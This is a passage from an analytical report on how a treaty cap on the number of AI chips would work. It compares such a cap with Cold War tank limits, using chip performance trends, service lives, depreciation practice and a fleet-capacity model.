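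Most of the increase came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about half of all peak speed and 73 percent of agentic capacity. In Li's model, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.3 times as high, based on the B300's figures in the table.

These capacities are calculated. In the one reported check, which used the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, Epoch AI found that a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The factor of eight would still hold if the H200 fell short of its prediction by the same proportion, but the check covered only the newer chip. The index also doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is, which affects real performance a good deal.

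Chipmakers claim even larger gains. Nvidia says a GB300 rack system can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200. It also claims that the Rubin has up to 10 times the agentic throughput of Blackwell per unit of energy, whereas Li's model projects 2.2 times the capacity per chip. Much of the difference is probably because "up to" figures are best cases, for which a maker can choose the workload and response time that suit its newest product best.

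Li's 2.2 is also well below the Rubin's 3.9-fold gain in peak 8-bit speed over the B300. Peak speed can therefore understate or overstate the gain in performance. It understated the step from the H200 to the GB300, when memory slightly more than doubled and other features improved. It may overstate the step to the Rubin, which has no more memory than the B300 and 2.75 times the bandwidth.

### What could slow or speed the trend

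One limit on growth is how short the number format can get. Moving from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 has given developers two doublings of speed on top of the gains from better manufacturing. Google Cloud says that native 4-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the matrix units in its TPU 8t and eases memory bandwidth limits, since shorter numbers take less time to move. But only two more halvings are possible before the format reaches a single bit, and a model loses accuracy when its numbers become too coarse. Speed at a fixed format would continue to grow after that, but at 16 bits the latest of the three steps was the smallest.

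The cost of memory could also slow the rise in performance per chip. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to a May 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This would matter less under a cap than in an open market, because an owner who can't buy more chips has more money to spend on each one. iXBT reports that Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much of this capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The change from Hopper to Blackwell was also unusually large.

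Makers can still put more silicon into each package. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom's newest packaging method allows more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon, compared with about 2,500 for conventional designs, and up to 12 stacks of memory. A package with 2.4 times the silicon could be roughly 2.4 times as fast without better transistors, if its owner can power and cool it. Specialisation may also help. Google now makes separate chips for training and inference, so each can leave out circuits that only the other needs.

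Performance per chip will probably keep rising for some years, though the exact rate is quite uncertain. The main reason not to read too much into the shrinking gains at 16 bits is that bigger packages can raise performance per chip, and making them depends more on engineering and cost than on new physics.

### A low and a high rate

Two of these rates are suitable for projecting what a capped number of chips could do. The low one is a doubling every 2.3 years, which is Rahman's trend for AI chips in general. The high one is growth of 1.6-fold a year, the rate for chips in leading supercomputers, which corresponds to d = 1.5 years. If the best chip today has performance P₀, the best chip t years from now has

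P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d)

so after five years it would be about 4.5 times as fast at the low rate and 10.5 times at the high rate. Nvidia's flagships from the A100 to the Rubin fall between the two at 16 bits and above both at 8 bits. The high rate is therefore not an upper limit, particularly for owners who mainly run AI agents.

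## How long do AI chips stay in use, compared with tanks?

Most AI chips probably stay in use for about four to eight years when their owners are free to keep them, while tanks often serve for thirty or forty years. The cloud companies that have retired whole generations of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs did so about seven or more years after launch, although the usual figure given for chips is three to five years.

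Some of the disagreement arises because people use "lifetime" to mean different things. A chip's physical life ends when it fails, and its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to justify running it. Its accounting life is the period over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts. A unit cap would count a chip for as long as the owner held it, even if it had no remaining value in the accounts. The relevant lifetime is therefore the service life, L, which ends when the owner retires the chip, usually at the end of its economic life unless it fails first.

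### How often chips fail

Mammadli, in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?*, cites David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, for the claim that about 9 percent of GPUs fail each year. The number matches a common calculation from Meta's paper on Llama 3, a language model that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. According to Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from the GPUs' memory. Scaled up to a year, that gives

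(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about nine events per hundred chips. But Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the job, and most memory errors go away once the chip has switched to a spare row of memory and restarted.

Replacements are much rarer in the other data he cites. The Delta cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced six cards in total, a rate of 0.36 percent a year for the A100s and 0.82 percent a year for the H100s. The H100 figure works out to only two replacements, so the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year.

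If a constant share f of chips fails each year, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t

Even if 9 percent of chips failed each year, three-quarters would still work after three years and 57 percent after six. At an annual failure rate of 0.82 percent, 95 percent would still work after six years.

The failure rate may rise as hardware ages. The longest records come from two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* describes a study of Titan, which ran from 2012 to 2019 with GPUs in stacked cages and cold air coming in at the bottom. In the bottom cage, more than 95 percent of GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent in the lowest positions of that cage but only somewhat above 60 percent in the highest, so cooling seems to matter a lot. Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,756 V100s.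 Zeoli reports that they ran at over 80 percent utilisation for five and a half years, and that only 0.4 percent ever had a double-bit error, a serious memory fault. Newer chips draw more power than either machine's GPUs and may not last as long.

The claim that heavily used chips last "three years at most" has a much weaker basis. Goedecke traces it to a 2024 social media post in which an anonymous investor quoted an unnamed Google architect, probably from a paid interview. News articles have since repeated it, including BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, which gives one to three years. Such short lifespans are hard to reconcile with the replacement and survival data above.

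### When a working chip stops paying its way

An owner with enough space and power will keep running a chip as long as it earns more than its running costs, whatever its purchase price was. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data centre, and its rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. Amazon charged $4.10 in 2020, so the rent has fallen by about 18 percent a year. If it kept falling at that rate and running costs stayed flat, A100s would cover those costs until some time between 2031 and 2033, when the oldest would be 11 to 13 years old.

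*AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that AI chips have much shorter economic lives. Nvidia says that older chips find buyers for lighter work. Kshirsagar replies that there are too few such buyers to absorb the supply, and that Nvidia releases a better chip every 12 to 18 months. A used chip also needs power, cooling and expertise, and the firms that have these are mostly the ones selling used chips.

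Kshirsagar's main evidence was rental prices. The price of renting an H100 had fallen about 70 percent from its peak of over $8 an hour. In December 2025, Silicon Data, which tracks these prices, put the hourly rate at $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. Kshirsagar concluded that renters were paying little more than the chips' running costs.

Rents have risen since then. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on Silicon Data's figures, says that the H100 went from just under $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents have risen 35 percent since January, based on data from Ornn that the venture capital firm a16z published, and that A100 rents are also higher than at the start of the year. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in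 mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

These rent increases weaken Kshirsagar's evidence, at least for now. His own figures can also be read differently, since $1.35 is more than three times Zeoli's running cost for an A100. Zeoli counts only power and data-centre space, so including staff and repairs would narrow the gap. But rents rose because computing power is scarce, so the increases don't show what old chips would earn in a glut.

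Kshirsagar also makes an argument that doesn't depend on current rents. If an owner is short of electricity, covering running costs isn't enough to justify keeping an old chip, because a new one could do several times as much work with the same power. Goedecke says that Oak Ridge shut down Titan for a similar reason: it still worked, but newer hardware was a better use of the money. A unit cap would also give owners a reason to replace old chips, because each one would take up a slot that a newer chip could use.

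However, owners can't always replace old chips with new ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, an air-cooled A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts and fits in older data-centre halls designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's current Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, so an owner would have to rebuild an older hall before installing them. Until then, the owner can either keep using old chips or leave the hall empty. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029.

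A chip may also stay in service after its first user is done with it. Microsoft is winding down an agreement to rent computing power from Oracle because the older Nvidia chips no longer meet its needs, according to unnamed sources in Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). But Oracle said in September that it had rented out the GPU capacity due for renewal that quarter at prices 20 percent higher than before, and that most of those chips were at least four years old.

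### What cloud companies have kept and retired

In February 2026, Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that AWS had never retired an A100 server unless it failed. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) quotes him as saying that there was still demand for them, partly from customers whose scientific calculations need more precise numbers than the newest chips handle well. This is good evidence against a three-year life but little evidence about longer ones, because the A100 was less than six years old at the time. Garman also said that servers last five to six years.

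Google's claim covers a longer period. Amin Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, said that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still running at 100 percent utilisation, according to BGR, which cites Data Centre Dynamics. He was describing only the TPUs that remain, so his statement doesn't show what share of the original stock survived. Both Garman and Vahdat work for companies that benefit when customers and investors believe that chips last.

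Retirement dates are more useful, because they show when a company stopped offering a chip. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* quotes an analysis of the dates for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure scheduled its V100 machines for retirement in September 2025, about 7.5 years after the chip's launch. It had scheduled machines with three older Nvidia chips (the K80, P100 and P40) for retirement in August and September 2023, seven to nine years after those chips launched. Google Cloud kept its last P100s, a chip from 2016, until September 2026, according to Zeoli. He adds that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. A chipmaker can also hasten retirement by ending software support. In August 2025, Nvidia released a version of its CUDA programming software that no longer supported the V100's generation.

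These periods start at the chip's launch, so they overstate how long most chips were in use. For example, if Azure bought a V100 in 2020 and retired it in 2025, that chip was in use for five years. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, so some of the chips in CoreWeave's contract could be only five years old when the contract ends.

It is also too early to know how long the chips from the current boom will last. Zeoli calculates that if the number of installed chips grows by 50 percent a year and each lasts six years, 61 percent of them are at most two years old. With no growth, 33 percent would be. So a fast-growing fleet contains few old chips, however long they last.

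### What the accounts assume

Companies choose the accounting life themselves. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of a company that buys $1 billion of GPU servers. For the same servers and the same cash payment, the company reports an expense of about $167 million a year if it assumes a six-year life, or $200 million if it assumes five years.

His table lists the periods given in five companies' recent annual reports. The figures for the last two companies below come from SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

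| Company | Accounting life of servers (years) | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6, with some at 5 | From 5 to 6 in 2024, then some back to 5 in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 | Most servers to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 | – |
| CoreWeave | 6 | From 5 in 2023 |
| Lambda | 5 | – |
| Nebius | 4 | – |

None of the five annual reports lists GPUs separately, so the periods cover servers in general. On 1 January 2025, Amazon and Meta changed theirs in opposite directions. Amazon shortened the period for some equipment, citing the pace of progress in AI, and this added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Meta lengthened the period for most of its servers, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion.

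Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks these depreciation periods are too long. Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports his estimate that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry calls the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era".

His accusation is about profits, and it could be right even if every chip ran for a decade. A chip that earns most of its money early should lose most of its book value early, but these companies mostly write off the same amount each year. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 would bring in half of its six-year net earnings in the first two years. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips which still work don't prove the accounting is right. Nor would wrong accounting prove that chips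 are retired early, since a chip can lose most of its value and stay in use for years.

### How good is the three-to-five-year figure?

A top chip stays competitive at training large models for roughly three years. Several experts in Mammadli's article put this at 18 months to three years. Bader estimates 18 to 24 months, followed by another five years of running finished models, for a total of about seven years. SiliconANGLE describes a similar progression, from training in the first two years to routine batch work in the fifth and sixth.

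Estimates of a chip's full life are longer. Epoch AI assumes a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years. Tim DeStefano of Georgetown University, also in Mammadli's article, estimates an economic life of three to five years and a physical life of five to ten.

A range of four to eight years for L fits the evidence better than three to five. The low end allows for late purchases, a shortage of power or a glut, and the high end is close to Azure's retirement dates. Five years is still reasonable for calculations, though towards the low end. These estimates assume that owners can add new chips without giving up old ones, which a cap would prevent.

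### How long tanks serve

The main tanks of the CFE period stayed in use much longer than AI chips. The Soviet army adopted the T-55 in 1958, and in 2023 Russia took T-54s and T-55s out of storage for its war in Ukraine. The T-72, the Leopard 2 and the M1 Abrams entered service between 1973 and 1980, and armies were still using and modernising all three in the 2020s.

| Tank | Entered service | First gun | Some later upgrades |
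|---|---|---|---|
| T-55 | 1958 | 100 mm | Laser rangefinder and extra armour (T-55AM, 1980s); 105 mm gun (Slovenia's M-55S, 1990s) |
| T-72 | 1973 | 125 mm | Reactive armour (1980s); thermal sight (T-72B3, 2010s) |
| Leopard 2 | 1979 | 120 mm | Thicker turret armour (A5, 1990s); longer gun (A6, 2001) |
| M1 Abrams | 1980 | 105 mm | 120 mm gun (M1A1, 1985); separate thermal viewer for the commander (M1A2, 1992) |

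As with chips, a tank design stays in use longer than most individual tanks. Factories built these models over many years, and many tanks then spent decades in storage. A tank that its army maintains and modernises stays in use for roughly thirty to forty years, though this is an estimate from these histories, not a measured average.

Tanks can last this long partly because armies can replace the parts that age fastest. The US Army has obtained many of its newer Abrams by rebuilding older ones with better sights, electronics and armour. Under the CFE's rule, a rebuilt tank still counted as one tank, so a party could improve its tank force without buying new tanks or changing its count.

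A chip's owner can't add circuits to it, but better software can still raise its useful output. Ma cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that software improvements can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. So neither a tank nor a chip represents a fixed amount of capability, though the chip's TPP would stay the same.

### How much quality varies within one count

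The US Army used weapon effectiveness indices to rate a tank's firepower, mobility and survivability against those of a reference tank. In the 1980s, the Congressional Budget Office used scores of this kind to compare NATO's ground forces with the Warsaw Pact's. The result depends on how much weight analysts give each quality.

The M1A1's gun has 1.2 times the calibre of the T-55's, and the M1A1 has about 1.6 times the engine power per tonne (roughly 26 horsepower against 16). An index that averaged only these two ratios would fall between 1.2 and 1.6, whatever the weights. A Rubin is almost 13 times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit precision.

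That would badly understate the difference between the tanks, because it leaves out armour and sights. In the Gulf War, US forces destroyed large numbers of Iraqi tanks and lost very few M1A1s, but loss ratios are a poor measure of the tank itself because they also reflect training, air power and tactics.

Suppose negotiators had agreed that one M1A1 was worth five T-55s. The two entered service 27 years apart, so quality would have doubled about every 12 years:

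27 / log₂ 5 ≈ 11.6 years

The best new chip is five times as fast as the best one released only a little over five years earlier, even at the lower of the two growth rates for chips.

### Service life and doubling time

How much the items in one count can differ depends on their service life and doubling time. If the best model becomes twice as good every d years, and an owner always buys the best model and keeps it for L years, the newest item is 2^(L/d) times as good as one about to be retired. For chips, the table uses the low growth rate (d = 2.3 years) and the high one (d of about 1.5 years).

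| Service life of a chip | Doublings, low rate | Newest against oldest | Doublings, high rate | Newest against oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 2.7 | 6.6 times |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 4.5 times | 3.4 | 10.5 times |
| 6 years | 2.6 | 6.1 times | 4.1 | 17 times |
| 8 years | 3.5 | 11 times | 5.4 | 43 times |

Tanks have no agreed doubling time, so nobody can fill in the same table for them. Assuming a doubling time of 12 years, a 40-year service life would span more than three doublings, compared with 2.2 for a chip that lasts five years at the low rate. Tanks included in the same count could therefore vary in quality as much as chips do.

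The clearer difference is how quickly owners replace the items being counted. If tanks last 40 years and chips last five, an army that replaces its tanks at a steady rate will replace a quarter of them in a decade, while a chip owner will replace every chip twice.

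## How much computing power would a fixed number of chips come to hold?

Over ten years, the computing power of a fixed number of chips would grow about 20-fold if the best chip's performance doubled every 2.3 years, and about 110-fold if it improved 1.6-fold a year. Owners who replaced their chips more often would have more computing power at any given time, but their computing power would not grow faster in the long run. A cap would still slow growth a great deal, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

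The 20-fold and 110-fold figures come from a simple model that combines the doubling time d and the service life L from the previous sections.

### From one chip to a whole fleet

Suppose a cap allows N chips and the owner always holds all N. As before, the best chip on sale t years from now has performance P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/d). The owner buys only the best chip on sale, keeps each chip for L years and spreads purchases evenly over time. The owner therefore replaces N/L chips each year.

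A chip that is now a years old was the best on sale when the owner bought it. Since then the best chip has improved by a factor of 2^(a/d), so the old one has 2^(−a/d) times the performance of the newest. The ages run evenly from 0 to L, and averaging over them gives

(1/L) × ∫₀ᴸ 2^(−a/d) da = (1 − 2^(−L/d)) × d / (L × ln 2)

Multiplying this average by the number of chips and the performance of the newest one gives the total capacity:

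C(t) = N × P(t) × (1 − 2^(−L/d)) × d / (L × ln 2)

If every chip were brand new, the fleet would hold N × P(t) of computing power. The rest of the formula is the average chip's performance as a fraction of the newest chip's. L/d is the number of times performance doubles during one service life, so a chip about to be retired has 2^(−L/d) of the newest chip's performance. The ln 2, about 0.69, comes from averaging over an exponential curve.

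Time appears only in P(t). Over any period of T years, capacity therefore grows by

C(t + T) / C(t) = 2^(T/d)

which is exactly how much the best new chip improves. N and L have cancelled out. The reason is that the fleet has the same mix of ages every year. It always contains some three-year-old chips, for example, and next year's three-year-old chips will be better than this year's by one year of progress. The same is true at every other age.

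### One million chips

This example assumes a cap of one million chips, d = 2.3 years (Epoch AI's trend for AI chips in general) and L = 5 years, which is towards the low end of the range for service life. The owner therefore replaces 200,000 chips a year.

| Age of chips (years) | Number of chips | Average performance (newest chip = 1) | Share of total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 200,000 | 0.86 | 33% |
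| 1–2 | 200,000 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2–3 | 200,000 | 0.47 | 18% |
| 3–4 | 200,000 | 0.35 | 14% |
| 4–5 | 200,000 | 0.26 | 10% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 100% |

The average chip has about 52 percent of the newest chip's performance. If the newest chip is a Rubin, worth 4 H100-equivalents at 16 bits, then under the model, one million chips would provide about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Ten years later, the same number of chips would provide about 42 million.

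Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. One million chips would reach that level after about seven and a half years, or about five and a half at the high rate of improvement.

The owner could also replace the whole fleet at once. Capacity would nearly double, because the average chip's computing power would rise from 52 percent of the newest chip's to 100 percent. The owner could make this gain only once, and would have to replace all the chips continually to keep it.

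Negotiators might respond by lowering the cap. Halving it to 500,000 chips would halve the capacity in the formula, but capacity would return to its earlier level after one doubling time, which is 2.3 years at the low rate. Growth would offset a 90 percent cut in about 7.6 years at the low rate and 4.9 years at the high one. To stop capacity from growing, the parties would have to lower the cap every year.

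Even at first, halving the number of chips could cut computing power by less than half. An owner who had to give up 500,000 chips would presumably scrap the oldest and keep the newest half of the fleet, which holds 68 percent of its capacity. If the owner then kept buying 200,000 chips a year and used each for two and a half years, capacity would stay about a third lower than without the cut. Improvements in chips would make up that loss in 1.3 years.

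### What a longer or shorter service life would change

| Case | Doubling time d (years) | Service life L (years) | Average chip relative to newest | Gain from replacing everything at once | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, low rate | 2.3 | 3 | 66% | 1.5-fold | 20-fold |
| Chips, low rate | 2.3 | 5 | 52% | 1.9-fold | 20-fold |
| Chips, low rate | 2.3 | 8 | 38% | 2.6-fold | 20-fold |
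| Chips, high rate | about 1.5 | 3 | 54% | 1.9-fold | 110-fold |
| Chips, high rate | about 1.5 | 5 | 38% | 2.6-fold | 110-fold |
| Chips, high rate | about 1.5 | 8 | 26% | 3.8-fold | 110-fold |
| Tank-like item (illustration) | 12 | 40 | 39% | 2.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

At the low rate, an owner who replaced chips after three years instead of eight would raise capacity by a factor of about 1.7. That is less than the gain from two years of progress in chips, and the owner would have to buy almost three times as many chips a year. Some owners would pay for this, but over a decade, improvements in the chips would raise capacity much more.

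The last row is only an illustration and assumes that tank quality doubles every 12 years. The average item in such a fleet has about 39 percent of the newest item's quality, much like a fleet of chips that improve at the high rate and last five years. The two averages are close because they depend only on lifetime divided by doubling time (L/d), which is about 3.3 for the tank-like item and 3.4 for the chips. But ten years of progress improve the tank-like fleet by a factor of only 1.8, and it would take 12 years for better quality to offset a halving of the fleet. A limit on the number of tanks could therefore have meant roughly the same thing for a decade even if negotiators ignored quality, while a chip cap would lose much of its meaning within a few years.

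### How much growth a cap would prevent

Even with a 20-fold increase, computing power would grow much more slowly under the cap than without it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI earlier estimated that growth since 2022, including that rush, was 3.3-fold a year.

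The rate may be falling further, though the evidence Epoch AI notes for this isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

These figures describe the flow of new chips, while a cap would limit the stock that owners hold. The stock is the sum of the flow over the last L years. If the flow is F per year and has been growing by a factor g every year, the stock is

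S = F × (1 − g^(−L)) / ln g

With g = 2.5 and L = 5, S is about 1.08 × F, so the stock equals about 13 months of sales at the current pace. The stock grows 2.5-fold a year as long as sales keep growing at that rate. About 85 percent of it comes from the last two years of sales, and retirements cancel only about 1 percent of the new capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its totals because they probably make little difference.

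When the growth of sales changes, the growth of the stock changes later. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while the capacity added that year was 2.7 times the 2024 figure. The stock grew faster than sales because of the earlier boom. The same delay would make freezing annual sales a much weaker measure than freezing the stock. If the computing power sold each year stayed at its current level, the stock would still grow about 4.6-fold over five years before retirements balanced purchases.

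The computing power sold also exceeds the computing power in operation, because chips take time to install. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A cap would have to specify whether chips in warehouses count.

The table compares the growth of capacity with and without a cap, starting from 1 in each case.

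| Years | Capped, low rate | Capped, high rate | Uncapped, 2.5-fold a year | Uncapped, 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 98 | 14 |
| 10 | 20 | 110 | 9,500 | 190 |

If the 2.5-fold trend continued, freezing the number of chips would prevent most of the growth. After five years, an uncapped fleet would have about 22 times the capacity of a capped one at the low rate, and about nine times at the high rate. Uncapped capacity would grow 20-fold in a little over three years, while capped capacity would take ten years at the low rate. At the high rate, a capped fleet would take about twice as long as an uncapped one to reach any given level. A government that wanted time to prepare for more powerful AI could reasonably value a delay of several years.

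However, the uncapped figure for the tenth year is not a forecast. If each chip improved at the low rate, growth of 9,500-fold would require about 470 times as many chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 19 million had been sold by September 2025, so 470 times as many would be roughly nine billion, more than one for every person alive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI warns that its rapid growth is not guaranteed to continue after 2026.

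The last column shows a slower path. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, projected that available computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Dean attributed 1.35-fold annual growth to more efficient chips and 1.65-fold to higher production. After 2027, he expected a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.35 gives the 1.7-fold annual growth in the table.

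On this path a cap would prevent much less growth. Over ten years, capped capacity would grow 20-fold and uncapped capacity 190-fold, or about nine times as much. A cap prevents only growth in the number of chips, so it achieves less if that number would have grown slowly anyway. Dean also measures efficiency per unit of silicon area. If makers put more silicon into each chip, a cap on packages would also fail to prevent some of the growth he counts as higher production.

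### Where recent growth came from

Dividing 2.5 by the improvement in the best chip suggests that the number of chips grows about 1.6 to 1.8-fold a year. The sales data show a smaller role for numbers. Epoch AI's estimates cover five chip designers from the first quarter of 2024 (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). In that quarter these companies sold about 1.7 million chips with 0.9 million H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2025 they sold about 2.7 million chips with 3.9 million. Converted to annual rates, this is

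2.6 (computing power) ≈ 1.34 (chips) × 1.95 (power per chip)

so better chips accounted for roughly 70 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If governments had frozen the number of chips sold per quarter in early 2024, computing power per quarter could still have grown almost twofold a year.

This is the most serious weakness in the case for the cap, though the period is only 18 months and includes Nvidia's change from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia's main product went from 1 H100-equivalent to about 2.5 in that time, and a jump that large doesn't happen every 18 months. The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are also rougher than those for Nvidia. Over a longer period, increases in the number of chips should account for more of the growth in computing power. But negotiators couldn't count on a cap to slow that growth much in the years just after a much more powerful generation of chips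 arrives.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Chips improve in steps, one generation at a time, rather than at the constant rate assumed in the model, and the computing power of a capped fleet would grow just as unevenly. Suppose an owner had bought Nvidia's leading chip in equal numbers each year, with A100s in 2022, H100s in 2023 and 2024, B200s in 2025 and B300s in 2026. The average chip would provide about 1.4 H100-equivalents. That is 60 percent of a B300 but only 35 percent of a Rubin, so when the Rubin became available, the possible gain from replacing the fleet would have risen from 1.7-fold to 2.9-fold.

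A lasting slowdown would reduce growth, but with a delay. If chips stopped improving after five years, the fleet's capacity would still nearly double over the next five, as the best chips replaced the remaining older ones. It would then stay at about nine times its starting level. If the doubling time instead rose from 2.3 to 4.6 years halfway through the decade, total growth would be about 13-fold rather than 20-fold.

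Steady replacement is the least realistic assumption at the start of a cap, because the cap would probably follow years of rapid buying and most chips would be fairly new. If the number of chips had been growing by 50 percent a year and each chip lasted five years, the average chip would have 64 percent of the newest one's performance. Replacing chips at a steady rate from then on would lower that share to 52 percent within five years, so capacity would grow about 16-fold in the first decade instead of 20-fold.

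If owners kept every chip for its full five years, few would be due for replacement at first, and capacity would grow by only about a third in two years, compared with 83 percent under steady replacement. The chips from the boom would then be replaced together, and by the end of the fifth year capacity would match the steady-replacement case, at 4.5 times its starting level. Officials who reviewed the cap after two years might therefore conclude that it was working much better than it was.

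The model also assumes that owners buy only the best chip. The 19 million chips in Epoch AI's estimates to September 2025 averaged about 0.86 H100-equivalents each, a third of a B300, even though most were recent. Many were small or cheap chips, such as Google's TPU v5e at 0.2 H100-equivalents. If a worldwide cap froze the number of chips at 19 million and owners began buying only the best ones, the average chip would come to have 52 percent of the newest chip's computing power. Total computing power would then grow about one and a half times as much as the formula gives, or roughly 31-fold in ten years at the low rate.

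Finally, the formula applies only if the cap binds, meaning that owners would hold more chips without it. If negotiators set the cap at twice the existing number of chips and that number was growing by 50 percent a year, the cap would have no effect for about 20 months. A shortage of electricity could also stop owners before they reached the cap. Capacity would then depend on speed per watt, which rose about 1.3-fold a year from the A100 to the B200, while speed per chip rose about 1.6-fold. The shortage, rather than the cap, would therefore make computing power grow more slowly than the formula predicts.

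## How would owners and chip designers respond to the cap?

Owners would replace working chips sooner, and designers would try to fit more computing power into whatever the treaty counted as one chip. Early replacement would raise a fleet's capacity once, by about a third in the example below, but bigger packages could raise it again with each generation. No cap on chips exists, so the evidence comes from prices, calculations, and chips that Nvidia redesigned to comply with US export rules.

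### When a new chip needs an old chip's slot

Without a cap, keeping an old chip and buying a new one are separate decisions. Let V be the yearly value of a chip's output and c its yearly running cost. The owner keeps the old chip as long as V(old) > c(old), and buys the new one if

V(new) − c(new) > K

where K is the yearly cost of the new chip, meaning its purchase price spread over the years the owner expects to use it. If both conditions hold, the owner runs the two chips side by side.

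Under a binding cap, the owner has to give up the old chip and whatever it still earns. Replacement pays when

[V(new) − c(new)] − [V(old) − c(old)] > K

If the two chips cost about the same to run, this becomes V(new) − V(old) > K. The owner replaces the old chip once the extra output is worth more than the yearly cost of the new chip.

Suppose the owner has an A100 in the slot and is considering replacing it with a GB200, the version of the B200 that Nvidia sells with one of its own CPUs.

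| Dollars per hour | A100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1.35 | to be found |
| Running cost | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Purchase cost | – | 1.27 |

The A100's rent is Silicon Data's figure for December 2025, and its running cost is Zeoli's estimate. For the GB200's running cost, the example assumes that costs rise in proportion to power. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025 and the GB200's performance per dollar at 1.76 times the H100's. A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so it costs about 26,000 × 2.5 / 1.76, or $37,000. That covers only the accelerator, so the example adds 50% for the server and network. It then spreads the total over five years of continuous rental, without interest.

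After running costs, the A100 earns $0.95 an hour, or about $8,300 a year. Without a cap, the owner would keep it and add a GB200 if the GB200 rented for more than $2.27 an hour. Under a cap, the GB200 would have to replace the A100, so it would need to rent for more than $3.22 to make up for the lost $0.95. H100s rented for $2.74 in mid-October 2026, so the GB200, which is 2.5 times as fast, very probably earns enough. A100 rents have risen since December, but even if an A100 rented for $2 an hour, the GB200 would need to rent for only about $3.90.

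Replacing the A100 with an H100 would have lost money in December 2025. The H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, so on the same assumptions the swap would have cost $0.89 an hour and brought in only an extra $0.45. But a binding cap would keep owners from buying some chips they wanted, which would make computing power scarcer and should raise rents. If all rents were 60 percent higher, even this swap would be profitable.

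In March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that as Blackwell production grew, "You can't give Hopper away," according to Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025). Rents in 2026 for the H100, a Hopper chip, show that he was wrong about a market where owners can keep Hoppers alongside Blackwells. He would be closer to right under a cap, because every Hopper would take up a slot that a newer chip could use.

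### What a slot would be worth

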